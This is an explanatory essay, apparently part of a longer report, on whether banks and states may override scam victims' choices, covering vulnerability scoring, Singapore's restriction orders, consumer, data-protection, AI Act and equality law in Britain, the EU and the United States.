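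The soft defence can justify more than a pause, but it then depends heavily on the bank being right. Ulster Bank was sure that its customer was being scammed, but his £10,000 was going to a real charity. If a bank treats a customer's refusal to believe its warning as a sign that they have been deceived, the customer cannot persuade it that the payment is genuine.

A customer's insistence is usually evidence that the payment is genuine. Suppose that 20 of 100 suspicious payments are scams and the bank telephones all 100 customers. Half of the 20 victims change their minds, while the other 80 customers all insist on paying. Of the 90 people who still want to pay, 10 are victims, so the chance of a scam has fallen from 20% to 11%. Details of the conversation, such as a story that matches a known scam script, could raise it again. But a denial alone should make the bank less suspicious, even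 though real victims typically deny being deceived too.

A bank that keeps blocking a payment the customer insists on making needs evidence that doesn't depend on the customer's attitude, such as reports from other victims who paid the same account. A vulnerability score is poor evidence for continuing to block the payment. It may show that people like this customer are deceived more often than average, which is a reason to ask about the payment. But neither a high nor a low score establishes whether a particular customer has been deceived. A recently widowed 78-year-old with a high score, for example, can still make a free and informed choice.

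Some customers also half believe the warning. A man might tell his bank that Alice is probably a fraud, but that her messages are the best part of his day and he can afford £50 a month. Another might put £500 into a scheme he thinks has a one in ten chance of being legitimate. Neither is mistaken about the facts, and Mill thought only the person taking a risk can judge whether it is worth taking. A bank that blocks these payments for the customer's own good is practising hard paternalism.

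### Whose judgement counts

Seana Shiffrin, an American philosopher of law, argues in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) that people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement for someone else's, on a matter that is properly the other person's to control, because they think their own judgement is better. She thinks paternalism is wrong because this attitude is insulting, so an act can be paternalistic without restricting anyone's freedom. A bank that refuses a customer's payment can be acting paternalistically even though the customer still has the money and can use another bank.

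On this account, the bank's reasons matter as much as what it does. A bank might refuse a payment because it doesn't want to deliver money to criminals, just as a shopkeeper might refuse to sell a knife to someone who seems about to use it on a neighbour. A bank that refuses for this reason isn't claiming to know the customer's interests better than the customer does. British banks also have a financial reason to refuse, since they may have to reimburse the loss.

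Shiffrin's view also gives a bank a reason to share its evidence. If the bank knows that four other people have reported the receiving account, it can tell the customer, who can then use that information instead of being asked to defer to the bank because its system has raised a concern. The law sometimes prevents a bank from explaining itself, and evidence won't convince everyone, but a bank that withholds evidence it could have shared treats the customer's judgement as not worth engaging.

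The weakness of this account is that it leaves out how much the insult matters. Someone who has lost S$130,000 might gladly have accepted the insult to avoid the loss.

### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore has gone further than most countries in blocking people who have been warned and still want to pay. Its Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, lets the police order banks to stop a scam victim from moving their own money. An AFP report in The Standard describes the Act as probably the first law of its kind.

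The Act, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2025), sets two conditions for an order. An officer must have reason to believe that the victim will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw money to give to one, or borrow to benefit one. The order must also be necessary to protect the victim, given the time that police, relatives or others need to reduce the risk. Sun Xueling, the minister who took the bill through Parliament, promised that the police would use orders only as a last resort, after failing to persuade the victim (Sun (2025), in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*).

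Sun told Parliament that officers would consider whether the victim is still in contact with the scammer, has already sent money, still believes the scammer and is likely to pay again. A vulnerability score is not part of this test. The police may learn of a case from a bank or a relative, or by tracing the accounts that scammers use. A score could help a bank decide which cases to report to the police, but the police need evidence of an ongoing scam before they can act.

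The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) explains that the order stops transfers, cash machine withdrawals and all credit, and goes by default to the seven banks that hold most consumer accounts. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, to a maximum of 180 days. People under an order can ask the police for money for daily expenses and bills. They can also appeal to the Commissioner of Police, who may decide from the documents without a hearing. The order stays in force during the appeal, and the Commissioner's decision is final.

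The police have used the power less than the government expected. Sun predicted five to ten orders a month, but the Singapore Police Force had issued 18 by 30 June 2026, a year after the law took effect. This may be because the threat of an order makes persuasion easier, or because officers are more cautious than Sun expected.

*Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Shanmugam, 2026) covers the first 12 orders, which the police had issued by 15 February 2026. The police had lifted one early because the person no longer seemed likely to pay a scammer. Two had reached the maximum duration, and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and the police had approved their requests.

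### Elon Musk and the trading mentor

The first order shows why many people support the law. The Star's *Elon Musk ‘needed’ her to save his business* (2026) describes a 75-year-old woman who met a man on TikTok in 2022 and believed he was Elon Musk. Scammers used AI to impersonate Musk on video calls, usually in the middle of the night. Over three years she sent them about S$600,000, mostly in small transfers that attracted no attention. The money came from an account she shared with her 83-year-old husband, and the couple had planned to spend some of it on his heart surgery.

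In April 2025, she tried to send S$67,000 at once. Her bank raised the alarm, but neither the police nor her daughters could persuade her that she was being deceived. The police issued the order on 10 July, according to Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026). She then contacted an estate agent about selling her home, and when her husband refused to let her, she told him she wanted a divorce.

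The police extended the order five times, and it ended on 5 January 2026. She was never persuaded, and she still speaks to "Musk". But in late 2025 she was diagnosed with psychosis, and her daughters began managing her money under a lasting power of attorney, which she had evidently signed while she was well. Her daughters call the order the best thing that ever happened to the family.

The diagnosis makes the order much easier to defend, since Mill made an exception for people who are delirious. But the police did not have the diagnosis when they acted in July. The woman had heard the evidence and rejected it, and at that point she would have looked much like someone who was merely stubborn.

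The same article describes "Charlie", another person under an order, and mentions no such diagnosis for him. Charlie, who is in his 70s, put S$8,000 into a fake trading app on the advice of a "mentor" he had never met. An officer spent more than two weeks trying to convince him by telephone and in person before the police issued an order in November 2025. Charlie couldn't see how he was losing money when the app showed S$80,000 in profits. He changed his mind in January, when he tried to withdraw the profits and couldn't.

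Charlie's case suggests that time can help even when argument doesn't, because a scam may eventually become obvious to the victim. The soft defence fits well here because Charlie wanted to make money, and the order kept him from losing more until he could see for himself that he wasn't making any.

Both cases also involve harm to other people, and preventing that isn't paternalism. The woman was spending her husband's savings as well as her own. Charlie's mentor had sent him other victims' money to invest, so Charlie was unknowingly helping to launder it. Sun added that some victims later ask the government for financial help. These are good reasons to step in, but they don't apply to a single person with no dependants who is losing only their own money and would never ask the government for help.

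### Why six months?

Feinberg's theory does not easily explain the time limit. A pause to find out whether a choice is voluntary should take days, and the police issue an order only after they have made up their minds. The rest of the 180 days is for persuasion, or in Sun's words "to bring the individual to his senses". If the victim still believes the same lie on day 181, the choice is no more voluntary than it was on the first day. Yet the order must then lapse, even if the victim is about to pay.

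Sun defended the limit partly as respect for autonomy and partly on grounds of resources, saying "we cannot handhold the victim indefinitely". After the maximum period, she said, responsibility must lie with the individual. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the victim isn't really choosing. The limit makes more sense as a safeguard against police mistakes. If an officer has misjudged someone, a fixed limit guarantees that the person will regain access to their money without having to convince anybody.

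### The objections in Parliament

Eugene Tan, a law professor quoted in Singapore Law Watch's *How did S'pore end up needing nanny laws to save scam victims*, called the proposed law "paternalistic or intrusive" rather than draconian, because it extends the state's reach to "willing" victims. Members of Parliament raised more specific objections, and Sun answered them:

| Objection | Sun's reply |
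|---|---|
| People should be able to opt out (Hazel Poa) | Orders are temporary, a last resort, and lapse after the maximum period |
| A trusted friend or relative should be able to freeze the account instead of the police (Jamus Lim) | The police decide, but may hold off if a relative agrees to monitor the account |
| Regular bill payments should continue (Hazel Poa) | The ministry agrees, but banks would need major system changes |
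| Victims should get independent legal advice (Razwana) | They are free to find their own, and can appeal |
| Orders would also freeze joint accounts (Hazel Poa) | This is not ideal, but the police will help the other holders to get money |

The reply about opting out is the least convincing. Suppose a healthy 60-year-old, with no scam in progress, signs a statement at a police station asking the police never to freeze her accounts for her own protection. Lim (2025) suggested allowing such advance directives in *Can the Government Protect People from Themselves?* Her choice would be as voluntary and informed as any choice about the future, so it would be hard paternalism for the police to ignore it. Scammers might coach their victims to opt out, but a one-year delay before the directive takes effect could reduce that risk. Lim still supported the bill on balance.

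Lim also asked how the police could be sure of spotting a scam when professionals are sometimes fooled. Sun replied for the government that the police will act only on "clear and incontrovertible evidence" of an offence if the victim knows the supposed scammer in real life. For remote scams, they need only meet the ordinary standard of reason to believe. The final decision on an appeal rests with the head of the force that made the order, though an independent appeal would be a useful check on the police's judgement. A person who wants a lawyer may also have to ask the police for the money to pay one.

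The objection about bills has grown stronger. In January 2025, Sun said the ministry would keep working with banks to exempt some payments. By March 2026, the ministry had decided not to prioritise graduated restrictions, such as a daily limit, because banks would have to change their systems. People under an order must therefore still apply to the police for access to their own money.

Singapore treats some suspects more flexibly than victims. In September 2026, Parliament passed a law that lets the police restrict the services available to "mules", people who let scammers use their accounts. Mules under these restrictions can still bank in person at the counter (Goh, 2026, *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*), but victims under a restriction order can't. A deceived victim may walk into the branch and withdraw the money for the scammer, which is a reason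 for the difference. But it doesn't explain why a victim couldn't have, say, S$100 a day without asking. Twelve or 18 people are too few to justify rebuilding seven banks' systems, but a branch could pay out a standing weekly allowance without new software.

### Unwise decisions and mental capacity

Countries had ways to protect people from bad financial decisions long before Singapore's Act, but most apply only to people who lack mental capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, every adult is presumed to have capacity, and an unwise decision alone does not prove otherwise. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand, remember or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. The test applies to one decision at a time, so someone may be able to manage a weekly budget but not an investment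 portfolio. Singapore's capacity law follows the same principles.

Most scam victims would pass this test. Charlie understood what the police told him but thought it was false. Even if being in love with a scammer stops a victim from properly weighing the warning, the law treats that person as competent unless an impairment is the cause. English judges can still protect some of these victims. In *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), the Court of Appeal confirmed that judges can protect adults who have capacity but are under someone else's coercion or undue influence. In Singapore, the police decide whether to step in, which is faster but less independent than leaving it to a court.

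If a bank's vulnerability model uses signs of cognitive decline and gives a customer a high score, staff may start to treat every odd purchase as a symptom. But the legal presumption is that the customer has the capacity to make their own decisions. The score might be a reason to suggest that the customer sign a power of attorney while still able to, but it isn't an assessment of capacity.

### Helping people decide

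The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) goes further than capacity law. Article 12 says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, including the right to control their own finances, and that states must give them the support they need to exercise that capacity. In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention said that countries should replace substitute decision-making, where somebody else decides, with supported decision-making, where the person decides with help. It added that protection from undue influence must respect the right to take risks and make mistakes.

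The convention doesn't cover scam victims in general, since being deceived is not a disability, but the method could work for anyone. A supporter would help the customer test the story instead of telling them it is false. For an investment, the obvious test is to ask for the money back, which is what finally convinced Charlie. The request has to be large because, according to the Singapore Police Force, some scammers pay small returns at first. For a romance, the customer might ask to meet in person. A video call is no longer a fair test, since the fake Musk passed one.

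The committee wants supporters to follow a person's "will and preferences", but a scam victim's wishes can conflict with each other, so support doesn't resolve every case. The woman in Singapore preferred to send the money, but she may also have wanted her husband to have his operation. A supporter who acts on the second wish has to decide which is more truly hers, and that comes close to deciding for her.

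The idea that safety can deprive people of something important is older than the convention. In a 1972 article on the "dignity of risk", Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, argued that carers who remove every danger from people's lives also remove ordinary chances to try things, fail and learn, and treat them as less than full adults. The same argument supports letting bank customers lose small amounts. A woman who is free to spend £200 with a doubtful online seller, and sometimes regrets it, still runs her own life. The argument is much weaker when a loss would leave someone unable to take any further risks, as losing their life savings almost would.

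### When protection makes things worse

In their edited collection *Vulnerability* (2014), Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds describe what they call pathogenic vulnerability. Abusive relationships and unjust institutions can cause it, and so can measures meant to help that worsen an existing vulnerability or create a new one. The editors worry particularly about help that leaves people feeling more powerless.

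Blocking someone's money could make them dependent on whoever controls the account, and they may lose the habit of handling their own affairs. It can also support the scammer's story. Stomp's *'You feel like you will lose everything'* describes how scammers convinced a victim, Mrs Tan, that the police could not be trusted. If the police had then frozen her accounts, the scammers could have said that they had warned her. Blocking money can also isolate the victim. The first restriction order was followed by a threat of divorce, and a woman who cuts off her husband and daughters may have only the scammer left to talk to.

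Losing S$600,000 also makes a person dependent and powerless, so stepping in can still be justified, but the money saved is only part of the result. To find out whether an order has worked, the police would also need to ask, perhaps a year later, whether the person is managing their own money, who they talk to, and whether they would report another scam. The daughters' gratitude is good evidence about the family, but it doesn't show how the order affected their mother, whose accounts the police froze.

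### Limits that people set for themselves

Customers can avoid much of this by restricting their own accounts in advance. In *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin uses the example of Odysseus, who knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards them. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, so they restrain him on his own authority. Dworkin suggests that sensible people might likewise accept some limits on their future choices as a kind of insurance.

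Many Singaporeans have taken up one such limit, Money Lock, which lets bank customers set aside savings that nobody can transfer digitally. It covered 61,000 accounts and S$5.4 billion in early 2024, according to Lim. By June 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked close to S$49 billion, or roughly S$83,000 each. Members of the country's compulsory savings scheme can also block withdrawals, or name up to two people to receive copies of notices about important transactions. But Money Lock is better at stopping thieves than scammers, because a customer who believes a scammer can still withdraw the money another way.

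Take-up on this scale suggests that many people welcome protection they control. There is less evidence about how older people regard protection that others impose. Around 90% of respondents to Singapore's public consultation supported restriction orders, but people who answer consultations aren't a random sample, and Sun didn't break the figure down by age. *Upside and Downside Risk in Online Security for Older Adults with Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Mentis, Madjaroff and Massey, 2019) reports interviews with older people and their caregivers. It describes how keeping someone safe online can also reduce their independence, an effect that a bank will miss if it counts only the losses it prevents.

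The hardest question about a self-chosen limit is what to do when the customer wants it lifted. If the bank lifts it at once, a scammer only has to tell the victim to ask. If the bank never lifts it, a woman who set a limit at 70 can't buy a camper van at 74. The bank also doesn't know when the danger has passed. And the customer's earlier decision doesn't automatically take priority over the later one, because people change their minds for good reasons and she knows more about her life at 74 than she did at 70.

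A delay is the simplest compromise. The customer can tighten the limit immediately but has to wait a period chosen in advance, perhaps a week, to loosen it. Singapore's main banks already impose cooling periods on customers who raise their transaction limits. Britain's online gambling exclusion scheme, GAMSTOP, is stricter because people who sign up can't leave until their chosen term of at least six months ends. A patient romance scammer can still wait out a week, though, as they can a bank's hold.

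For slower scams, the customer could also name someone who must agree before the limit comes off early. This is close to Lim's proposal for a trusted administrator, and it gives that person power they could abuse. One safeguard is to let them shorten the wait but never lengthen it. For example, a customer who named their daughter would get the money within a day if she agreed, and after 60 days even if she didn't. The bank could use the 60 days to show the customer its evidence, but would then have to release the money, because the customer chose those terms.

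## What do consumer, data and equality laws require of protective profiling?

Few laws mention vulnerability scores, so whether a British bank may use one depends on more general rules. Consumer rules mostly push the bank to look for vulnerable customers, and it can break its regulator's rules by overlooking them. Data, AI and equality rules limit how it looks and what it does afterwards, and it can break data-protection law by intruding too far on customers' privacy.

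### The Consumer Duty

In July 2023 the FCA introduced the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for all retail customers, including vulnerable ones. Firms must check whether any group of customers is getting worse outcomes than another, and act if so. They must also add "appropriate friction" where it reduces the risk of harm, according to the FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025). A scam warning before a large payment is one example.

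The Duty doesn't require banks to score customers. MorganAsh's *When to be proactive or reactive when undertaking vulnerability assessments* quotes FCA guidance saying that firms need not identify every vulnerable customer. They should train staff to notice signs of vulnerability and make it easy for customers to disclose their needs.

Firms that wait for customers to disclose vulnerability miss most vulnerable customers. In the FCA's consumer research, only four in ten people with characteristics of vulnerability had told any financial firm about their circumstances. Of those who had, 58% said the firm made changes as a result. These figures suggest that about 23% of vulnerable customers had both disclosed their circumstances and received a change.

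The FCA reports that 24% of portfolio managers and 49% of firms with stockbroking clients had not identified any vulnerable customers. People who use stockbrokers are probably better off than average, but about half of British adults meet the FCA's definition of vulnerability, so firms that found none most likely had not looked for them.

British regulators seem comfortable with firms using scores to look for vulnerable customers. The FCA lists the use of AI to spot possible signs of vulnerability as good practice. In a joint statement with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, the FCA (2026) describes a firm that analysed transactions and chat messages to produce a potential vulnerability "score", then used it to adjust the support it offered. But the example doesn't show that the regulators would accept a bank blocking payments on the same evidence.

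### Finding people and then doing nothing

In a survey of 725 firms for the FCA's March 2025 review, about 88% said they had taken full or strong action to train frontline staff on vulnerability, but only 29% said they tested how a product affected vulnerable customers. The survey was voluntary, so its results probably make the industry look better than it is. When the FCA asked 29 firms for details of how they monitored outcomes, most could not show that they did this effectively for vulnerable customers.

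A smaller review of 38 firms in July 2026 found a similar gap. *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers* (Tuahene, 2026) reports that when the FCA asked firms how they adapted products for vulnerable customers, many instead described how they identified those customers. The law firm CMS adds in *FCA Review* that several firms could show that their changes were popular but not that customers were better off. In IFA Magazine's *FCA Consumer Duty review flags vulnerability gap firms aren't closing*, Greg Davies of the behavioural-finance company Oxford Risk says that flagging a customer as vulnerable does not amount to a plan for treating them.

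A bank with an accurate score could therefore still fall short of the Duty if it had no plan for the people it flagged. It would also need to know whether any plan it adopted worked, and the evidence on holds and warnings suggests that few institutions know this about their own plans.

The FCA consulted until 18 September 2026 on changes to the Duty, including new guidance on vulnerable customers, and expects to publish final rules in the first quarter of 2027, according to Travers Smith's *A lot of changes, not a lot of change* (2026). The guidance would set higher expectations for firms that are closer to consumers. High-street banks already deal with customers directly, so they should notice little difference.

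### Reimbursing vulnerable victims

A British scam victim's vulnerability can affect whether they get their money back. Payment firms must reimburse eligible victims up to £85,000, and may deduct an excess of up to £100. ClearScore's *APP scam reimbursement* explains that firms can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning from their bank.

The PSR's *PS23/4 APP scams policy statement* (2023) says that firms cannot refuse to reimburse vulnerable customers on this ground, and the PSR's *Policy clarifications* add that the sending firm cannot deduct the excess either. These protections apply only if the vulnerability materially affected the customer's ability to protect themselves from the scam.

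The difference is at most £100 for someone who loses £150, but it can be the full £20,000 for someone who sends that much after ignoring a clear warning.

A vulnerability score could help a customer claim this protection, since a bank that flagged her before the scam would struggle to deny that it had reason to think her vulnerable. But the legal test depends on how her circumstances affected her judgement in that particular scam, not on her score. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee protection, and a grieving widow with a low score could still qualify.

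The negligence exception affects few claims. Firms rejected about 1,700 claims, or 2% of the total, in the first quarter of 2026 because the customer had not been careful enough, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). That figure excludes careless customers whom firms reimbursed because they were vulnerable. Plenitude Consulting reports that victims have recovered 88% of their losses, or £316 million, since the policy began. The PSR (2026) sees no sign that the policy has made people significantly less cautious.

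Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation*, which used data from 23 payment firms, found that the policies had met most of their objectives and brought short-term net benefits. But outcomes for victims remain inconsistent, partly because some losses fall outside the scheme. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the PSR planned a formal consultation on this for December 2026.

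### Australia and the European Union

Australia comes closer to requiring protective profiling. Under its Scams Prevention Framework Act, passed in February 2025, regulated businesses are expected to identify classes of customers at higher risk of being targeted by scammers, and to warn them. The duties take effect for banks, telecoms companies or digital platforms only once the government designates that sector. Maximum penalties exceed A$50 million.

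A bank could meet this requirement without scoring individuals. It could treat cryptocurrency traders and recent migrants as two high-risk classes and write to everyone in each. This is cruder than a vulnerability score but needs less data about each person.

Australian victims have no automatic right to reimbursement. They can seek compensation when a business has broken its duties, so a bank that took reasonable steps may owe nothing. An Australian bank therefore has a reason to record every warning it sends to a high-risk customer. A British bank can rely on a warning only if the customer wasn't vulnerable.

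The European Union is replacing its payments law, which generally entitles customers to refunds only for unauthorised payments. Negotiators provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, but it has a long transition period and did not yet apply in December 2026. The regulation adds refunds for customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their payment provider, but provides no comparable refund for someone like Mr S in Jersey, who believed he was in a relationship.

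The regulation also deals with monitoring. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal described a transaction score, requiring payment firms to look for fraud by comparing each payment with the customer's usual habits, such as where, when and how they spend. It mentioned vulnerability in a separate article, which required firms to consider the needs of their most vulnerable customers when warning people about new kinds of fraud.

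### Which legal ground fits a score?

Data-protection law treats a vulnerability score as profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour, health or economic situation. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of an insurer that turns drivers' social media posts into a risk score, and warns that a pattern found in a large part of the population may not apply to a particular person.

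Under both British and EU law, a bank needs a lawful basis for making the score, and it must tell customers what it is doing, use no more data than it needs, and delete the data once it no longer needs them. Personal information must also not be misleading about matters of fact. Most people whom a score flags will never become victims, so a bank that writes "vulnerable" on all their files is recording something untrue about many of them, whereas "high score on 3 March" would be accurate.

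Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added a lawful basis that appears to suit protective profiling. The Act lists "recognised legitimate interests", purposes for which an organisation doesn't have to weigh its reasons against the effect on the person. The list, which took effect on 5 February 2026, includes safeguarding a vulnerable individual.

The definition is narrower than it sounds. An adult counts as vulnerable only if the organisation has reasonable cause to suspect that the person:

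- has needs for care and support;
- is experiencing, or at risk of, neglect or physical, mental or emotional harm;
- cannot protect themselves against it because of those needs.

Financial harm is not on the list. A bank could rightly argue that romance scams also cause emotional harm, but most people likely to be scammed don't need care. ICO's *Safeguarding condition* adds that an organisation should document how the adult meets the definition. This is feasible when a cashier is worried about one customer, but not when a model has to process a million people's data before anyone knows whom to worry about.

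Preventing crime, another purpose on the list, fits better. Mayer Brown's *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest* (2026) explains that this purpose covers a bank that analyses transaction histories to detect fraud. The bank must still need the data for that purpose, which is fairly easy to show for a suspicious payment but harder for a prediction that someone may meet a scammer next year.

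The ICO suggests that a regulated firm with a duty to treat at-risk customers fairly may be better off relying on a legal obligation. But the FCA says in its guidance that it doesn't expect firms to identify every vulnerable customer, so a bank may struggle to show that it needs a score to comply.

### When spending reveals illness

EU law gives health data extra protection, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data that reveals sensitive information only indirectly. A bank that used a model to infer dementia from missed bills and pharmacy purchases would therefore probably be handling health data, even if nobody there had seen a medical record.

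A condition in the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* seems well suited to protective profiling. It lets an organisation use health data without consent to protect the economic well-being of an adult "at economic risk". The organisation must have a good reason for not getting consent, for example that asking would undermine the protection, and the use must serve a substantial public interest.

The Act defines a person at economic risk as someone less able to protect their economic well-being because of physical or mental injury, illness or disability. Old age, bereavement and loneliness are not enough. The condition is also much better suited to individual cases than to screening programmes. In the earlier example, nearly all the older customers flagged for buying no clothes would keep their mental capacity. Most of them would not have been at economic risk in the Act's sense, so the bank could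 hardly claim that it had inferred their health to protect a person at economic risk.

The bank could try to rely on the condition for preventing unlawful acts instead, but it would still have to show that it needed the health data. It could also leave health out of the model. NICE Actimize's score omits health, and this legal difficulty may be one reason.

A bank that wants to check its model for ethnic bias may also lack the data. The FCA doesn't expect firms to start recording customers' ethnicity, but it wants them to use the data they already have. Its joint statement with the ICO describes a lender that compared rejected applications with customers' recorded support needs. The lender found that its software was automatically declining people with mobility needs whose main income was benefits, and it reviewed the policy.

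### When software decides alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes by itself if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

In the leading case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

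The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells vulnerability scores. If a French bank refused transfers whenever the score was high, the law might treat the vendor as making the decision, and the vendor would then owe customers the safeguards required for such decisions. If a high score only prompted an employee to phone the customer, the employee would still decide what to do about the payment.

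Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes the 2025 Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, in which the court confirmed that people have a right to a genuine explanation of an automated decision. This should help customers like Antonio in New Zealand, whose bank explained its hold badly. But a scam victim may pass the explanation to the scammer, who can use it to coach the next victim.

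Britain had almost the same rule until February 2026, when section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* calls the changes the most significant divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. British firms can now let software make significant decisions on most lawful bases, as long as they tell the person, let them respond to and contest the decision, and have a human intervene on request.

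The exception is that software cannot make a significant decision alone if a bank relies, even partly, on one of the new recognised legitimate interests to process data for that decision. The table shows the main options for a score that uses no health data.

| Lawful basis | What the bank has to show | Can software alone make a significant decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary legitimate interests | Its reasons are not overridden by the customer's interests | Yes, with safeguards |
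| Consent | The customer clearly agreed and can withdraw | Yes, with safeguards |
| Legal obligation | It needs the data to comply with a law | Yes, with safeguards |
| Recognised interest: crime | It needs the data to prevent or detect crime | No |
| Recognised interest: safeguarding | It needs the data to protect an at-risk adult | No |

Consent protects victims less than it appears to, because a scammer can tell them to withdraw it. A bank that relies on crime prevention as its legal basis can build the score without the balancing exercise, but people must then decide on the holds. If the bank wants its software to impose holds instantly, it must do the balancing exercise first.

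These limits apply only to significant decisions. The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that automatically freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be significant. Delaying a payment probably is if it causes someone to lose a house, but probably isn't if the payment is £30 and the delay is two hours. The ICO advises firms that can't reliably tell these cases apart to apply the safeguards to all of them.

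A person who approves whatever the software recommends does not count as human involvement. The draft says that the reviewer needs training, the authority to change the outcome and time to consider each case properly before the decision takes effect, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Spanish police officers could override VioGén's risk ratings but rarely did. If a bank's staff behaved the same way, its decisions might legally count as made by software.

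Consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Burges Salmon expected the code before the end of the year (*Automated decision-making*, 2026).

### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, if it distorts their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. The ban doesn't stop a bank from using a vulnerability score to warn customers, but the bank could break it if its sales team used the same score to find people who would accept a ruinous investment. A modern version of Epsilon's model, which picked out people likely to answer fraudulent letters, would be an obvious target of the ban.

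Another ban, on social scoring, stops organisations from rating people on their behaviour or characteristics over time and then treating them badly in an unrelated context. This gives European customers some protection if an insurer obtains a bank's fraud score, though the outcome of a dispute would depend on whether the two contexts were unrelated.

The Act also bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It does not ban predicting victims, but it classes AI that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim as high-risk. Such systems must meet requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. VioGén 2 would count as high-risk if it meets the Act's definition of AI.

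The Act is less strict with banks. It classes AI that assesses creditworthiness as high-risk, but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. A vulnerability score might not qualify for the exception, since it flags people before any fraud has occurred. The exception matters little if the bank uses the score only for protection, because the score then isn't assessing creditworthiness. Using the score in loan decisions would make it high-risk.

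The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as 2 December 2027 for police tools and credit scoring. The proposed delay did not affect the bans, which were already in force.

### Using age and nationality

British equality law gives banks unusual freedom to use age. The Equality Act 2010 bans age discrimination against adults in most services, but exempts financial services. If a bank considers age when it assesses risk, it must use relevant information from a source it is reasonable to rely on. It could probably use a table of confirmed scam losses by age, but not a manager's hunch about pensioners.

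The exemption covers only age. British law treats nationality as part of race, and a firm can't justify direct race discrimination with good statistics. If a British bank turned on the citizenship input in NICE Actimize's score and held more foreigners' payments as a result, it would be taking a serious legal risk. The EU's race equality directive also covers banking services, but it excludes different treatment based on nationality.

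Disability law gives banks an incentive not to detect dementia. A bank must justify treating a customer unfavourably because of something that arises from a disability, unless it didn't know about the disability and couldn't reasonably have known. That exception becomes harder for the bank to rely on as its model gets better at detecting dementia.

The EU has no general ban on age discrimination in services. The Commission proposed one in 2008, but it needs every member state's agreement and has never received it. National laws provide uneven protection. Finland's law covered the man who was refused credit partly because of his age. France also bans age discrimination in services, but allows differences in treatment that have a legitimate aim and use necessary and appropriate means.

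In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits in any aspect of a credit transaction. The Act doesn't cover a hold on money in a checking account, because that isn't a credit transaction. It would apply if the bank used its vulnerability score in loan decisions, and its regulations forbid a credit-scoring system from treating age as a negative factor for applicants aged 62 or over. A separate civil rights law bans intentional race discrimination in contracts, including those for bank accounts.

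In the United States, it has become harder to challenge neutral rules that have unequal effects. Americans call this disparate impact, and it roughly corresponds to indirect discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changing its rules to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. Some state laws still allow them. A Chicago customer with the same complaint as the two people who won against ING in the Netherlands would have little hope of federal help.

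### One customer in London, Paris and Chicago

Suppose a bank's model flags a 78-year-old woman based on her age, a fall in her travel spending, a rise in her pharmacy purchases and a first payment to a new contact. She then tries to send that contact 20,000 in the local currency, and the software holds the payment.

| | London | Paris | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the bank look for vulnerable customers? | Broadly yes, but not by scoring them | No equivalent general duty | No general federal duty |
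| May it use her age? | Yes, with relevant and reliable evidence | Only if necessary and appropriate | Federal credit law doesn't apply; state law may |
| May it infer illness from her spending? | Only under a specific condition | Only with explicit consent or a suitable law | No general federal ban |
| Can she demand a human decision? | Yes, if the hold is significant | Yes, if the hold is significant | No general federal right |
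| If it was a scam, will she be repaid? | Usually, up to £85,000 | Generally not | Generally not |

In London, the bank's weakest point is its use of the customer's pharmacy spending. If the model treats that spending as a sign of illness, the bank has to show that the illness puts her at economic risk, and it has no diagnosis. The flag alone also doesn't justify holding the money, because British rules require reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone else. If the bank releases the money and she turns out to have been scammed, she can cite the flag to support a claim that she was vulnerable.

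The Paris bank has the same problem with the pharmacy purchases and fewer ways to solve it, because the GDPR has no specific condition for protecting people's finances. The bank also has to justify using the customer's age. Evidence that older customers lose more would help justify its aim, but a court could still ask whether the bank needed her age when it already knew about the new contact. If someone posing as her bank had deceived her, the new EU regulation would eventually entitle customers like her to a refund.

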